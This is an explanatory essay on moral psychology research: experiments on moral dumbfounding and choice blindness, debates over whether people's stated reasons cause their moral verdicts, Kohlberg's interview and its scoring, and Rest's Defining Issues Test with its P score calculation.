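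The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, with a devil's advocate as in the original study. Participants could choose reasons from a list or add their own. None of the 21 who condemned the siblings changed their verdict. But after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

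By the original criteria, these 15 were dumbfounded. But all 21 later said they couldn't believe the sex would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Six could not say why they had withdrawn them. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

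These last explanations call for a little caution, because they too are answers to a "why" question that an interviewer asked after the event. The reasons participants withdrew are better evidence. They gave up some that the interviewer's argument did not rebut, such as that the siblings *could* have been hurt. Ten had objected that incest breaks a moral rule whether or not it harms anyone, yet seven of them said they were dumbfounded after hearing that there was no harm. So the interview hardly changed what people believed, though it greatly changed what they said.

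In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to find out how many people truly had no reason for their verdict. They asked 53 students to judge Julie and Mark. Four weeks later, they asked whether the students could believe that the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only if it harms someone. They counted a student as having no reason to condemn the siblings only if she accepted both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the siblings.

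The researchers interviewed these four. One changed her verdict, and another decided that harmless violations can be wrong after all. A third explained that "not OK" described society's view, which he didn't share. Only one man, or 1 in 53, saw the inconsistency and did not resolve it.

Royzman and colleagues report that this rate is not significantly greater than zero. That is an odd thing to test, because a single case would prove that dumbfounding exists, provided it was genuine. The interviews also reintroduced some of the social pressure that the researchers blame for Haidt's results. This time it pushed people towards consistency, and at least two of the four resolved the conflict when prompted.

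A larger problem is that beliefs about harm may result from the verdict. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues found that people readily see harm in supposedly harmless acts that they consider wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that condemning the siblings may have led some participants to believe that the siblings would suffer. They answer that such a person still has a reason, since she sincerely believes in the harm. That is true if having a reason means believing something that would justify her verdict. But a belief she formed only after judging can't have caused her judgement. Haidt's claim was about what produces moral judgements, so Royzman's findings refute his test more clearly than they refute his claim.

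### Risk as a reason

A participant can also accept that nobody was hurt and still condemn the siblings for taking a risk. Pointing out that no harm was done does not answer this objection. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A Reason-Based Explanation for Moral Dumbfounding*, compare such risk-taking to drunk driving. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed no one, but most people think he did something wrong because he could easily have killed someone.

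In several online surveys, Stanley and colleagues found that people who thought harm more likely also judged the acts more wrong. For a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are cousins, the correlations were .64 and .61. In the survey that measured both perceived harm and disgust, disgust had a correlation of .80 with wrongness for Julie and Mark. Disgust was also the stronger predictor in five of the six stories for which Stanley and colleagues measured both. Among Royzman's students, verdicts had correlated more strongly with doubts about the siblings' relationship (.60) than with disgust (about .30). However, the two teams measured disgust differently, and Royzman's students rated theirs six weeks after giving their verdicts. Correlations like these cannot establish whether people condemn the act because they see a risk or the reverse.

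Stanley and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 636 people. Half read about three ways the act could have gone wrong, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The other half read about three irrelevant ways the story could have been different, such as the cabin being in the mountains. On a seven-point scale, the reminders of risk raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for Julie and Mark, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer.

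Risk can therefore influence these judgements, but the effects are small, and people who had read only irrelevant alternatives to Jennifer's story already condemned her almost as harshly as the scale allowed. Perhaps they had thought of the risks unprompted, but the experiment can't show this. Stanley and colleagues add that many people find reasons about risk hard to put into words, and that one shouldn't infer from someone's silence in an interview that she had no reason.

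### Agreeing with a reason and judging by it

Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John then mentions that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat replies, "Yeah, exactly!" Pat sincerely agrees that the crowd is a reason to stay away, but it isn't why he declined. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, use a story like this to argue that researchers who use Royzman's questions will count too many people as having reasons. They propose that researchers attribute a judgement to a principle only if the person states the principle without a prompt and applies it consistently elsewhere.

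Three online studies about Julie and Mark had 723 participants in all. Participants gave a verdict, wrote down their reason and then read counter-arguments. Next, they were asked how there could be anything wrong with what the siblings did, and chose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong, it's wrong and I can give a valid reason, or it's wrong but I can't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounding. They treated "it's just wrong" as a statement of a norm, which favored Royzman's position. They also asked participants Royzman's questions about harm and norms.

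The second and third studies tested whether people applied the harm principle consistently by asking about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. The table shows how many people counted as dumbfounded under each way of deciding who had a reason.

| Dumbfounded participants in McHugh and colleagues | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
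| Leaving out anyone who endorsed the harm or norm principle | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Leaving out only those who also stated the principle unprompted | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but leaving people out over harm only if they also applied it consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The percentages depend heavily on the denominator, because each rule removes a different number of people. Of all 723 participants, Royzman's rule counts 11 (1.5%) as dumbfounded, close to his own 1 in 53. The strictest rule that McHugh and colleagues used in each study counts 87 (12%). The two teams therefore got much the same data, and their estimates differ by a factor of eight because they disagree about when someone has a reason.

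McHugh and colleagues' best argument for their rule concerns the 183 participants who said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Over half of them (98) had endorsed the harm principle or the norm principle, each of which was supposed to explain why people condemn the siblings. Only 11 had both endorsed and stated one. So agreeing with one of these principles does not make a person condemn the act. But some of the 98 may have thought that bad consequences were likely and that two adults are free to risk them. Expecting harm could still have been decisive for people who did condemn the act.

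Each of the added requirements also has a weakness. Only one of the 111 people in the second study stated, endorsed and consistently applied the harm principle, but the principle was tested in an extremely broad form, and hardly anyone thinks that every activity that might hurt someone is wrong. A person can accept boxing and still object to siblings endangering their relationship, and McHugh and colleagues grant that people may hold such narrower harm principles. The requirement to state a reason unprompted is more reasonable, but it assumes that people can put the reasons for their judgements into words, which Stanley and colleagues deny. It is also easy to admit "I can't think of a reason" in an online survey, particularly for someone who would rather not type one out.

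Still, nearly a fifth of these participants gave the dumbfounded answer without an interviewer present, so social pressure from an interviewer can't be the whole explanation. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just Wrong? Or Just WEIRD?*, also found dumbfounded responses outside the West, in samples of 165 people from China, 181 from India and 264 mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Royzman and colleagues had predicted that true dumbfounding would be especially hard to find outside Western universities, because people in more traditional societies can appeal to a wider range of moral rules. The newer results count somewhat against that prediction, although a person who says she has no reason may still have one.

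### Reasons for opinions people had not expressed

McHugh's first requirement also has the opposite problem, because people can state, unprompted, a reason that had nothing to do with their judgement. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a conjuring trick. They gave 160 people in Sweden a survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

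When a participant turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled off a strip of paper printed with some of the statements. Underneath were the same statements, but two now had the opposite meaning. Her ratings were unchanged, so if she had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden, she now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked her to read out some of the statements, including both altered ones, and explain her ratings.

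Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. This is known as *choice blindness*. The arguments these people gave for the reversed view can't have been what led them to their original ratings.

The result is less alarming for people with firm opinions than it may sound. Someone who rated a statement 6 out of 9 and then defends a 6 for its opposite has moved only from slight agreement to slight disagreement. Many of the questions also have good arguments on both sides, and a person may already have had some of each in mind. But choice blindness shows that people can give a sincere, fluent and relevant reason for a moral opinion they did not express. This is the reverse of dumbfounding, in which people hold a verdict but can't give a reason for it. A researcher who has only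 the verdict and the reason can't tell whether one led to the other.

### Disgust as a hidden cause

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tried to supply the cause of a judgement themselves. They hypnotised highly suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. The participants then judged short stories about acts such as bribery and shoplifting. On average, they condemned the acts more severely when the story contained their word.

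One story described Dan, a student council representative who tries to choose discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Nothing about this is objectionable, yet about a third of the people who found their word in the story rated Dan's behaviour as somewhat wrong. Some suspected that he was up to something, which is confabulation, and others said they didn't know why it was wrong, which is dumbfounding. This time the experimenters knew what had caused the judgement. Even so, most people saw nothing wrong with Dan, and the average rating stayed close to the harmless end of the scale.

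Later research casts doubt on how much irrelevant disgust affects moral judgement in general. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust with, for example, bad smells or unpleasant films. The average effect was very small (a standardised difference of 0.11), and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Hypnosis might be a stronger method than a bad smell, but it works only on a minority of people, so the hypnosis study only weakly supports a general theory of moral judgement.

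These doubts concern disgust at something unrelated to the act. Many people are disgusted by incest itself, and that could well contribute to their verdict on Julie and Mark, as one would expect from Stanley's correlations. It is also harder to say whether a judgement based on this disgust would lack a reason. Someone might take her disgust as a sign that something is wrong, whereas no one would accept the word "often" as grounds for condemning Dan.

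### Reasons that guide without words

Many rationalists, philosophers who defend the role of reason in moral judgement, accept that people judge quickly and explain themselves badly, but deny that this makes the judgements unreasoned. A good chess player may see at a glance that a move is a mistake, yet need a minute to work out that it exposes her king. The danger to the king was already her reason, although she had not put it into words and might have given the wrong reason if hurried.

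In *Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment* (2007), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons apply a similar idea to moral principles. On their view, a principle can belong to the standing structure of a person's mind and guide her verdicts without her being conscious of it. If she later cites that principle, she may be describing what guided her, even though she found the words only afterwards. They conclude that we cannot infer that people invent their explanations just because they make moral judgements quickly and explain them later.

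Hanno Sauer (2017) argues in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* that people's past reasoning, along with what they learn from others, can turn into habits of judgement. A person who once had to be persuaded that a common joke was cruel may now wince at it immediately. Haidt and Sauer would both classify her reaction as an intuition, but Sauer would add that she has it because of the reasons that persuaded her. An experiment that records a single verdict and a single explanation would not reveal this history.

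The comparison with skill is limited because chess players learn from losing, and it is much less obvious what would teach someone that her moral intuitions are mistaken. If everyone around her shares a prejudice, practice will make her quicker to apply it. Lacewing, who compares Haidt's account of how moral intuitions develop with that of the psychologist Darcia Narvaez, argues that intuition and reason are strongly connected if one understands reason broadly and expertise narrowly. That seems right, but it means we should trust a person's quick verdict as we would an expert's only if something in her training made it reliable.

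The rationalist reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. If a rationalist can always say that a dumbfounded person had a reason she couldn't express, no interview could count against his view. He needs to say which reason she had and what she would have done differently without it.

To test whether people condemn Julie and Mark because of the risk to their relationship, researchers could write two versions of the story that differ only in whether that risk is present. In the version without it, perhaps both siblings permanently forget the night. Researchers would have to check that participants believed this. If risk is the unspoken reason, a participant should condemn the version without the risk less, and she should also object to unfamiliar acts that endanger a close relationship in the same way. Both patterns would have to hold for individual participants over many cases, not only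 for the group on average.

If a participant's verdict stays the same when one plausible reason is removed, she may have had a second reason that was enough by itself, such as a rule against incest. The researchers would therefore need to remove the plausible reasons together as well as one by one. The more combinations they remove without changing her verdict, the fewer unspoken reasons could explain it.

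A change in the verdict is not quite enough either to show that a factor was the person's reason, because the word "often" also changed verdicts in the hypnosis study. The factor should also be one that she would accept as morally relevant once she knew its effect on her. Choice blindness suggests that people accept suggested reasons too easily, so researchers should mix the real factor with others that sound just as good but made no difference to her verdicts. If she accepts them all equally, her agreement is weak evidence of why she judged as she did.

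None of the dumbfounding studies described here removed the suspected reasons one at a time and followed each person's verdicts. Stanley's experiment did part of this by adding reminders of risk and comparing groups, and Cushman and colleagues had used controlled pairs to isolate other factors. The 69 people in McHugh's largest study who still counted as dumbfounded under his strictest rule would have been good candidates for the full test, since they had already said they could not think of a reason.

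## How does Kohlberg's interview score a justification?

The dumbfounding researchers took their control dilemma, about stealing a drug for a dying wife, from Kohlberg, who had been collecting people's reasons on such dilemmas since the 1950s. In his Moral Judgment Interview, a scorer assigns a stage to the reasons people give, regardless of what they choose. Trained scorers usually agree about the stage, but their agreement doesn't show whether those reasons led to the choice.

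Kohlberg built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who distinguished two kinds of moral thinking in children. In the first, children treat rules as sacred commands from adults and care more about the damage someone does than about what he intended. In the second, they see rules as agreements between equals and take intentions into account. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, describe how Kohlberg interviewed 84 adolescent boys and concluded that their reasoning took six forms, not two. In Kohlberg's theory, a person approaches a moral problem with the way of thinking she already has, and modifies it when it fails to make sense of the problem. Each stage reorganises the one before, so people have to go through the stages in order.

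### One dilemma, six kinds of reason

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist charges ten times what the drug costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less or to let him pay later. Should Heinz break into the shop and steal the drug?

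The stage definitions in the table follow Snarey and Samuelson. The reasons are illustrations, not quotations from interviews.

| Stage | What makes an act right | Heinz should steal, because | Heinz should not steal, because |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Obeying authority and avoiding penalties | He asked first, so they won't punish him much | Stealing is bad and he'll go to prison |
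| 2. Exchange | Serving one's own interests, often through a fair deal | He needs his wife, and she would do it for him | Prison would cost him more than he'd gain |
| 3. Good relations | Being a good person in the eyes of others and oneself | A good husband would do it | Everyone would think of him as a thief |
| 4. Social system | Doing one's duty and keeping society working | He took on a duty to her when he married | Society can't work if people break the law when desperate |
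| 5. Rights and social contract | Respecting basic rights and freely accepted agreements | Her right to live comes before a right to property | Fair laws protect everyone's rights, so he should work to change this one |
| 6. Universal principles | Treating every person as an end, by principles anyone could accept | Anyone who might be in her place would put life first | Other patients may need the drug as much, and their lives count equally |

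Stages 1 and 2 are preconventional, 3 and 4 conventional, and 5 and 6 postconventional. As the last two columns illustrate, people can defend either choice at any stage, so the choice doesn't determine the stage.

A short reason isn't enough to determine a person's stage. One such reason is that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because it's against the law. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) gives this as a typical Stage 1 reply from a child who talks as if there were nothing more to say. But *Measuring Moral Judgment* (Elm and Weber, 1994) points out that a person who mentions the law because she is worried about jail is reasoning at Stage 2, and one who mentions it because she wants to maintain social order is reasoning at Stage 4. The scorer can't tell these three people apart until the interviewer asks each of them why the law matters.

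Stage and choice are less separate at the top of the scale. Kohlberg thought people could reach a just decision by imagining that they did not know which person in the dilemma they would turn out to be. He believed that even the druggist would then agree that life must come before property, since he might turn out to be the wife. If so, Stage 6 reasoning nearly requires Heinz to steal the drug, and someone who reasons at that stage and disagrees has probably made a mistake.

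### What the interviewer asks

The psychologist Anne Colby and Kohlberg set out the current procedure in *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987). Its second volume, the *Standard Issue Scoring Manual*, contains scoring systems for three equivalent forms of the interview, each with its own dilemmas. In one form, the interviewer begins with the Heinz dilemma and then tells the respondent that Heinz has stolen the drug. A police officer who knows him must decide whether to report him, and a judge must decide whether to sentence him. The next dilemma is about Joe, a 14-year-old who has saved up for a summer camp that his father promised he could attend. His father now wants the money for a fishing trip, and Joe considers refusing.

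Each dilemma sets two *issues* against each other. These are life and law in the Heinz dilemma, conscience and punishment in the judge's dilemma, and contract and authority in Joe's dilemma.

After asking whether Heinz should steal the drug and why, the interviewer continues with prepared questions. Does he have a duty to steal it? Should he steal it if he doesn't love his wife? What if the dying person is a stranger, or a pet he loves? Should people generally do everything they can to obey the law? After nearly every answer, she asks "Why or why not?" She asks what Heinz *should* do, rather than what the respondent would do in his place, because Kohlberg wanted people's ideas of what is right.

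This makes the interview a production test, since respondents have to come up with their own reasons and can't raise their scores by picking an impressive sentence that someone else wrote. But the interview takes a lot of time and needs a skilled interviewer. Elm and Weber describe Weber's attempt to simplify it, in which one group of managers answered aloud and a similar group answered in writing. He found no difference between the two groups' stages, though Elm and Weber want more research before anyone relies on this.

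### From an answer to a number

Kohlberg and his colleagues had trouble with scoring for years, and Standard Issue Scoring was their third attempt. It has 17 steps. In the first six, the scorer divides the interview into separate judgements. In the next eight, she compares these with model judgements in the manual, and in the last three she works out the stage.

The scorer first sorts each judgement by its content. Its *issue* is the side of the dilemma it supports, so a reason for stealing the drug belongs to life and a reason against stealing it belongs to law. Its *norm* is the value the person appeals to, such as life, property, law or affiliation (ties between family members or friends). Its *element* is why the person thinks that value matters. Colby and Kohlberg list 17 elements, including having a duty, avoiding punishment, good or bad consequences for a group, and serving human dignity.

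The scorer then looks for a matching *criterion judgement*, a model judgement that the manual assigns to a particular stage. She compares the respondent's remark with model judgements that have similar content. This is meant to ensure that the candidate stages differ in how the respondent reasons, not in what the respondent is talking about.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a respondent answers the Heinz dilemma like this:

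> He should steal it. A good husband would do that for his wife, and if he were the one dying, he'd want her to do it for him. No decent person would think badly of him. He also took on a duty to look after her when he married her. But it's still stealing, and if people broke the law whenever they thought they had a good reason, society couldn't function.

A scorer might divide and classify the answer as follows.

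| Judgement | Issue | Norm | Element | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good husband would do it | Life | Affiliation | Upholding character | 3 |
| He would want her to do it for him | Life | Affiliation | Taking another's perspective | 3 |
| Decent people wouldn't think badly of him | Life | Affiliation | Reputation | 3 |
| Marriage gave him a duty | Life | Contract | Having a duty | 4 |
| Society couldn't function | Law | Law | Consequences for the group | 4 |

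The stages here come from the general definitions, whereas a real scorer would need a match in the manual for each judgement. The example also counts all five judgements equally, which simplifies the procedure. Three of the five are at Stage 3 and two at Stage 4. A researcher could report this as a mixture of the two stages, or as a weighted average that runs from 100 (all reasons at Stage 1) to 500 (all at Stage 5). To compute the average, she multiplies each stage by its share of the reasons, adds the results and multiplies by 100:

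100 × (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4) = 340

The score can depend heavily on how the scorer reads one remark. If the scorer takes the remark about marriage to mean only that good husbands keep their word, it belongs to Stage 3, and the average falls to 320.

The average also discards information that matters to the theory. Someone with 80% of her reasons at Stage 3 and 20% at Stage 5 would score 340 too, although Kohlberg thought that people do not mix stages that are so far apart. And the calculation treats the steps from Stage 3 to Stage 4 and from Stage 4 to Stage 5 as equal. Kohlberg's theory puts the stages in order but gives no distances between them, so Elm and Weber describe stage scores as ranked categories.

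### Twenty years of interviews

To show that people pass through the stages in order, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly. For *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman repeatedly interviewed 58 boys over 20 years, starting when the boys were 10, 13 or 16.

Elm and Weber judge the study's reliability figures to be well within the usual limits. These figures are correlations, which mainly show whether two scorings put people in the same order. Two scorers' results can correlate almost perfectly even if one scorer is consistently more generous. A high correlation is also easier to get from a sample that runs from ten-year-olds to men in their thirties than from a class of university students, because the differences between people are larger. So the figures are good evidence that scorers can tell a typical child's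 reasons from a typical adult's, but weaker evidence that they can detect small differences between adults.

The boys moved through the stages in the order Kohlberg had predicted. None skipped a stage, and only a few percent of the comparisons between consecutive interviews showed a move backward. Snarey and Samuelson conclude from this and later research that people change one stage at a time.

Macmillan's textbook graph based on these data, *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rises and then falls, while Stage 4 grows steadily into adulthood. Stage 5 becomes more common with age but remains rare. The sample was entirely male and relatively well off, so it can't show how common each stage is in the population.

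This result is somewhat circular, because a scoring method revised to fit a developmental sequence is more likely to show one. In 1969, using an earlier scoring method, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer found that some students who had scored highly at school seemed to drop back to Stage 2 at university. Kohlberg later revised the stage definitions and the scoring. According to Elm and Weber, one aim of the new method was to define more clearly how each moral concept develops.

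However, the manual's definitions of the stages could not guarantee that a man's scores would rise from one interview to the next if the scorer didn't know which interview came first. The most natural reading of the result is that boys like these really did learn to give different kinds of reasons in a fairly regular order.

What the participants learned is less certain. They may have come to judge by new kinds of reasons, as Kohlberg believed, or they may have learned which reasons adults accept and continued to reach their verdicts in some other way. In either case, a boy who says at 10 that Heinz will go to prison, and at 20 that society depends on law, would get the same scores.

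### What happened to Stage 6

Scorers no longer assign anyone to Stage 6, so the weighted average stops at 500. Elm and Weber note that the recent manuals leave that stage out, and that researchers generally count all postconventional reasoning as Stage 5.

Crain gives two reasons for the change. Kohlberg and other researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned at Stage 6, and Kohlberg had concluded that his dilemmas were not useful for distinguishing it from Stage 5. Thinkers at both stages can say that the wife's right to live outweighs the druggist's property. The Stage 6 thinker should differ in having a broader idea of justice that explains *why* the right to life comes first, but the interview didn't bring this out.

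Kohlberg kept Stage 6 as a theoretical stage, the point towards which moral reasoning develops. *Moral stages* (Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer, 1983), published in the same year as the longitudinal study, has a section on the "attenuation" of Stage 6.

Removing Stage 6 from the manual was the right decision for a measure, but it weakens the theory. Kohlberg claimed that the later stages are better than the earlier ones, and he used Stage 6 to explain what they are better at. Without people who reason at Stage 6, the claim that development leads there depends on philosophical argument. A critic can accept the longitudinal data up to Stage 4 or 5 and still deny that the sequence ends at Stage 6.

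### Structure and content

Kohlberg took the score to measure the *structure* of a person's moral reasoning, not its *content*. Content includes whether she thinks Heinz should steal the drug, and whether she cares more about life, law or loyalty. Structure is how she organises these concerns, for example whose point of view she can take into account. A respondent at Stage 2 knows that other people have their own interests. One at Stage 3 can also see a relationship as a third person would, and one at Stage 4 can consider how a rule affects a whole society.

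Kohlberg had several reasons for thinking that an interview could reveal this structure. Respondents have to build their own arguments, and follow-up questions make it harder to rely on borrowed phrases. He also thought of the stages as what Elm and Weber call "hard" stages, meaning that a person should reason in the same way about very different problems, except during a short transition between stages. If so, a few dilemmas are enough to show how she reasons about morality in general, just as a few problems can show whether a child understands subtraction.

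But even if someone consistently reasons at one stage, her stage doesn't explain her verdict on Heinz, since people at the same stage can defend opposite choices. Two people who both think of society as a system may disagree because one cares more about the stability of the law and the other about the duties of marriage. At best, then, structure and content together produce the verdict. Kohlberg can accept this, but it means that his score leaves out content, which matters a great deal to what people decide.

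### If the reasons come after the verdict

Elm and Weber report that Colby and Kohlberg designed the interview to elicit, among other things, how people use their moral beliefs "to make and justify moral decisions". The interview directly records only the justifications, so researchers have to infer how people made their decisions. The experiments on controlled pairs give some reason to doubt that inference.

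Suppose that a respondent decides by gut feeling that Heinz should steal the drug and only then thinks of her reasons. Much of what Kohlberg found would still hold. To explain how general law-breaking would damage society, she must be able to think about society as a system, whether the explanation occurs to her before or after her verdict. Her score would therefore still be evidence of the kinds of reasons she can construct. It is weaker evidence of what she can't do, because she may understand a consideration that she didn't think to mention or couldn't put into words. The longitudinal findings would still describe how people's justifications develop, and it would still be useful to know which arguments she is likely to offer in a jury room or a classroom.

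We would have to give up the claim that her stage describes how she judged. We would learn nothing from her Stage 4 reasons about what made her favour stealing the drug. Researchers also couldn't explain a change in children's verdicts by a change in their stage, because the verdicts and the justifications might change for different reasons. Snarey and Samuelson cite brain scans that showed different patterns of activity in lower-stage and higher-stage reasoning. But these scans don't show whether the reasoning came before the verdict, since people who reason differently could show different activity even if they all reasoned after deciding.

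If people often act first and find their reasons later, that would also be a problem for Kohlberg's view of what makes an act moral. According to an overview from the research service EBSCO, he held that a right action performed without a reason isn't a moral action. A reason found afterwards doesn't meet this standard, so much apparently moral conduct would fail it, even among people with high scores.

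Respondents may still sometimes judge by the reasons they give. Heinz's situation is unfamiliar to most of them, the interviewer gives them time, and many probably work out their answer as they talk. According to Ericsson and Simon's account of verbal reports, that is a good time to ask people what they are thinking. But even if respondents judge by their stated reasons when they deliberate slowly, we need separate evidence that people do so in the many quick judgements they make in ordinary life.

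Some of the interviewer's questions come close to a controlled pair. If a respondent says that Heinz should steal the drug because he loves his wife, and then says that he should steal it even if he doesn't love her, love can't be her whole reason. But the scoring procedure has the scorer match any further reasons in the second answer against the manual, without checking whether the respondent's verdicts follow the reasons she gave before.

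Researchers could also test whether a particular stage of reasoning influences verdicts by choosing cases in which the reasons at two stages have different implications. For example, two people might both say that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, one because he would go to jail and the other because society depends on people obeying the law. The experimenter could then give both a version in which nobody will ever find out about the theft. If the first person judges by the reason she gave, she should now be more willing to let Heinz steal the drug. The second should change her verdict much less, unless she thinks that a theft weakens the law only when people hear about it. If both change their verdicts equally, the difference in their stages shows how they talk about the law but not how they judged Heinz.

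## How do written tests measure moral reasoning without an interview?

In the early 1970s James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, tried a much less laborious method than Kohlberg's interview. He wrote the reasons himself and asked people which ones mattered most. According to *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997), Kohlberg encouraged him but compared the project to alchemy, because getting a measure of moral development from a multiple-choice test sounded to him like turning lead into gold.

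Rest published the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in 1974, and by 1999 about half a million people had taken part in studies that used it. It is a recognition test because respondents rate and rank reasons that someone else wrote. The German psychologist Georg Lind designed another recognition test in the 1970s, but his score measures something different from Rest's.

### From producing reasons to recognising them

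Rest's method grew out of his 1973 dissertation, which *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002) describes. He gave people statements typical of each of Kohlberg's stages, asked them to restate each one, and asked how convincing they found it. He then compared their answers with the reasons they had given in a Kohlberg interview. People who understood the statements at one stage also understood those at the stages below. Many understood reasoning above the stage they mostly used in the interview, and they tended to prefer the highest stage they understood.

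This suggests that interviews underestimate people. A woman who says only that a good husband would steal the drug may still see the force of an argument about rights when she reads one. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) think this is one reason why Kohlberg found so little postconventional reasoning, which is much more common on the DIT. They also draw the comparison with grammar in *DIT2*.

Rest and his colleagues also cite Nisbett and Wilson, and argue that people can't observe the processes behind their moral judgements. They point out that people interviewed by Kohlberg sounded like John Rawls, those interviewed by the psychologist Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists, and those interviewed by a third team said they didn't deliberate at all. Perhaps respondents repeat what they think psychologists believe. But the answers may also differ because the three teams interviewed different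 people about different things and chose which answers to publish.

A recognition test helps people who understand a consideration but lack the words for it. It is much less clear that it helps with the problem Nisbett and Wilson raised. A respondent who marks a consideration as important isn't reporting what caused her verdict, so her answer can't be wrong about the cause, but it doesn't reveal the cause either. Like Pat, who agreed about the crowded beach, she may accept a reason that played no part in her decision. To connect test answers to decisions, Rest and his colleagues assume that the ideas people bring to the test also guide their decisions elsewhere. *About the DIT*, a short guide from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which runs the test, likewise uses the word "presumably" when it introduces this link.

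Respondents may also not fully understand the statements they choose. Narvaez and Bock conclude from the dissertation that people first prefer the statements of a new stage, then comprehend them, and finally produce such reasons themselves. A respondent may therefore choose a statement that she could not yet restate. Rest's group would say that she understands it tacitly, but she may just like how it sounds.

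One way to check is to test comprehension without asking people to restate anything. Rest's group gave people 11 paragraphs, each containing a moral argument, and asked them to pick which of four sentences best summarized each one. Among 140 people ranging from junior high school pupils to graduate students, the number of correct answers correlated .67 with DIT scores. Among 96 adults aged 25 to 28, the correlation was only .34, which means comprehension accounted for about 12% of the variation in their scores. The correlation would shrink in a group so similar in age, but much of the variation among these adults could still come from something other than comprehension.

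### A starving family and twelve questions

The current version of the DIT, from 1999, replaces Heinz with Mustaq Singh, whose family is close to starvation during a famine in northern India. A rich man in his village is hoarding food until the price rises. Mustaq considers stealing a small amount that the man probably wouldn't miss.

The respondent first rates how strongly she favours or opposes taking the food, on a seven-point scale. As in Kohlberg's interview, this choice does not affect her score. She then rates, on a five-point scale, the importance of 12 questions that someone might ask when thinking about the case. These include whether the community's laws should be upheld, whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family, what values will be the basis for social cooperation, and whether laws are getting in the way of a claim that every member of society has. Finally,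 she ranks the four questions she considers most important.

Rest and his colleagues deliberately kept the questions short and cryptic, because a full argument for stealing the food might attract anyone who wants Mustaq to steal it. Respondents have to complete a fragment themselves, so the researchers expect them to find it important only if they already have the ideas to do that. Someone who thinks of society as a system of cooperation between strangers can understand the question about values, while others will probably find it vague and move on.

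The group calls these organised sets of ideas *schemas*, and uses three of them instead of six stages. The personal interest schema combines Stages 2 and 3, which people's answers to the DIT do not separate. The maintaining norms schema corresponds to Stage 4, and the postconventional schema to Stages 5 and 6. No schema covers Stage 1, because the test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old. Rest also gave up the idea that a person is *at* a stage. He thought people use several kinds of reasoning at once and develop by using the higher ones more often, so he scored them on a continuous scale.

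### From rankings to a P score

The best-known of these scores is the P score, the share of ranking points that a respondent gives to postconventional questions. For each dilemma, the question she ranks first gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, for a total of 10.

Suppose that a respondent ranks the questions about Mustaq as follows:

1. whether laws are getting in the way of a basic claim
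2. whether the community's laws should be upheld
3. what values will be the basis for social cooperation
4. whether a loving father would naturally steal

If her first and third choices count as postconventional, she earns 4 + 2 = 6 points. Say that she earns 4, 3, 7 and 2 points on the other four dilemmas. Her total is 22 out of a possible 50, and her P score is

100 × 22 / 50 = 44

The original DIT had six dilemmas worth a total of 60 points. If she had earned 5 more points on a sixth dilemma, she would have scored 100 × 27 / 60 = 45. The highest possible score on the original version is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional questions.

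The P score leaves out a lot of information. This respondent gave 28 points to other considerations, and her score would be the same whether those considerations were all about the law or all about who stands to gain. Her 60 importance ratings don't affect the score either.

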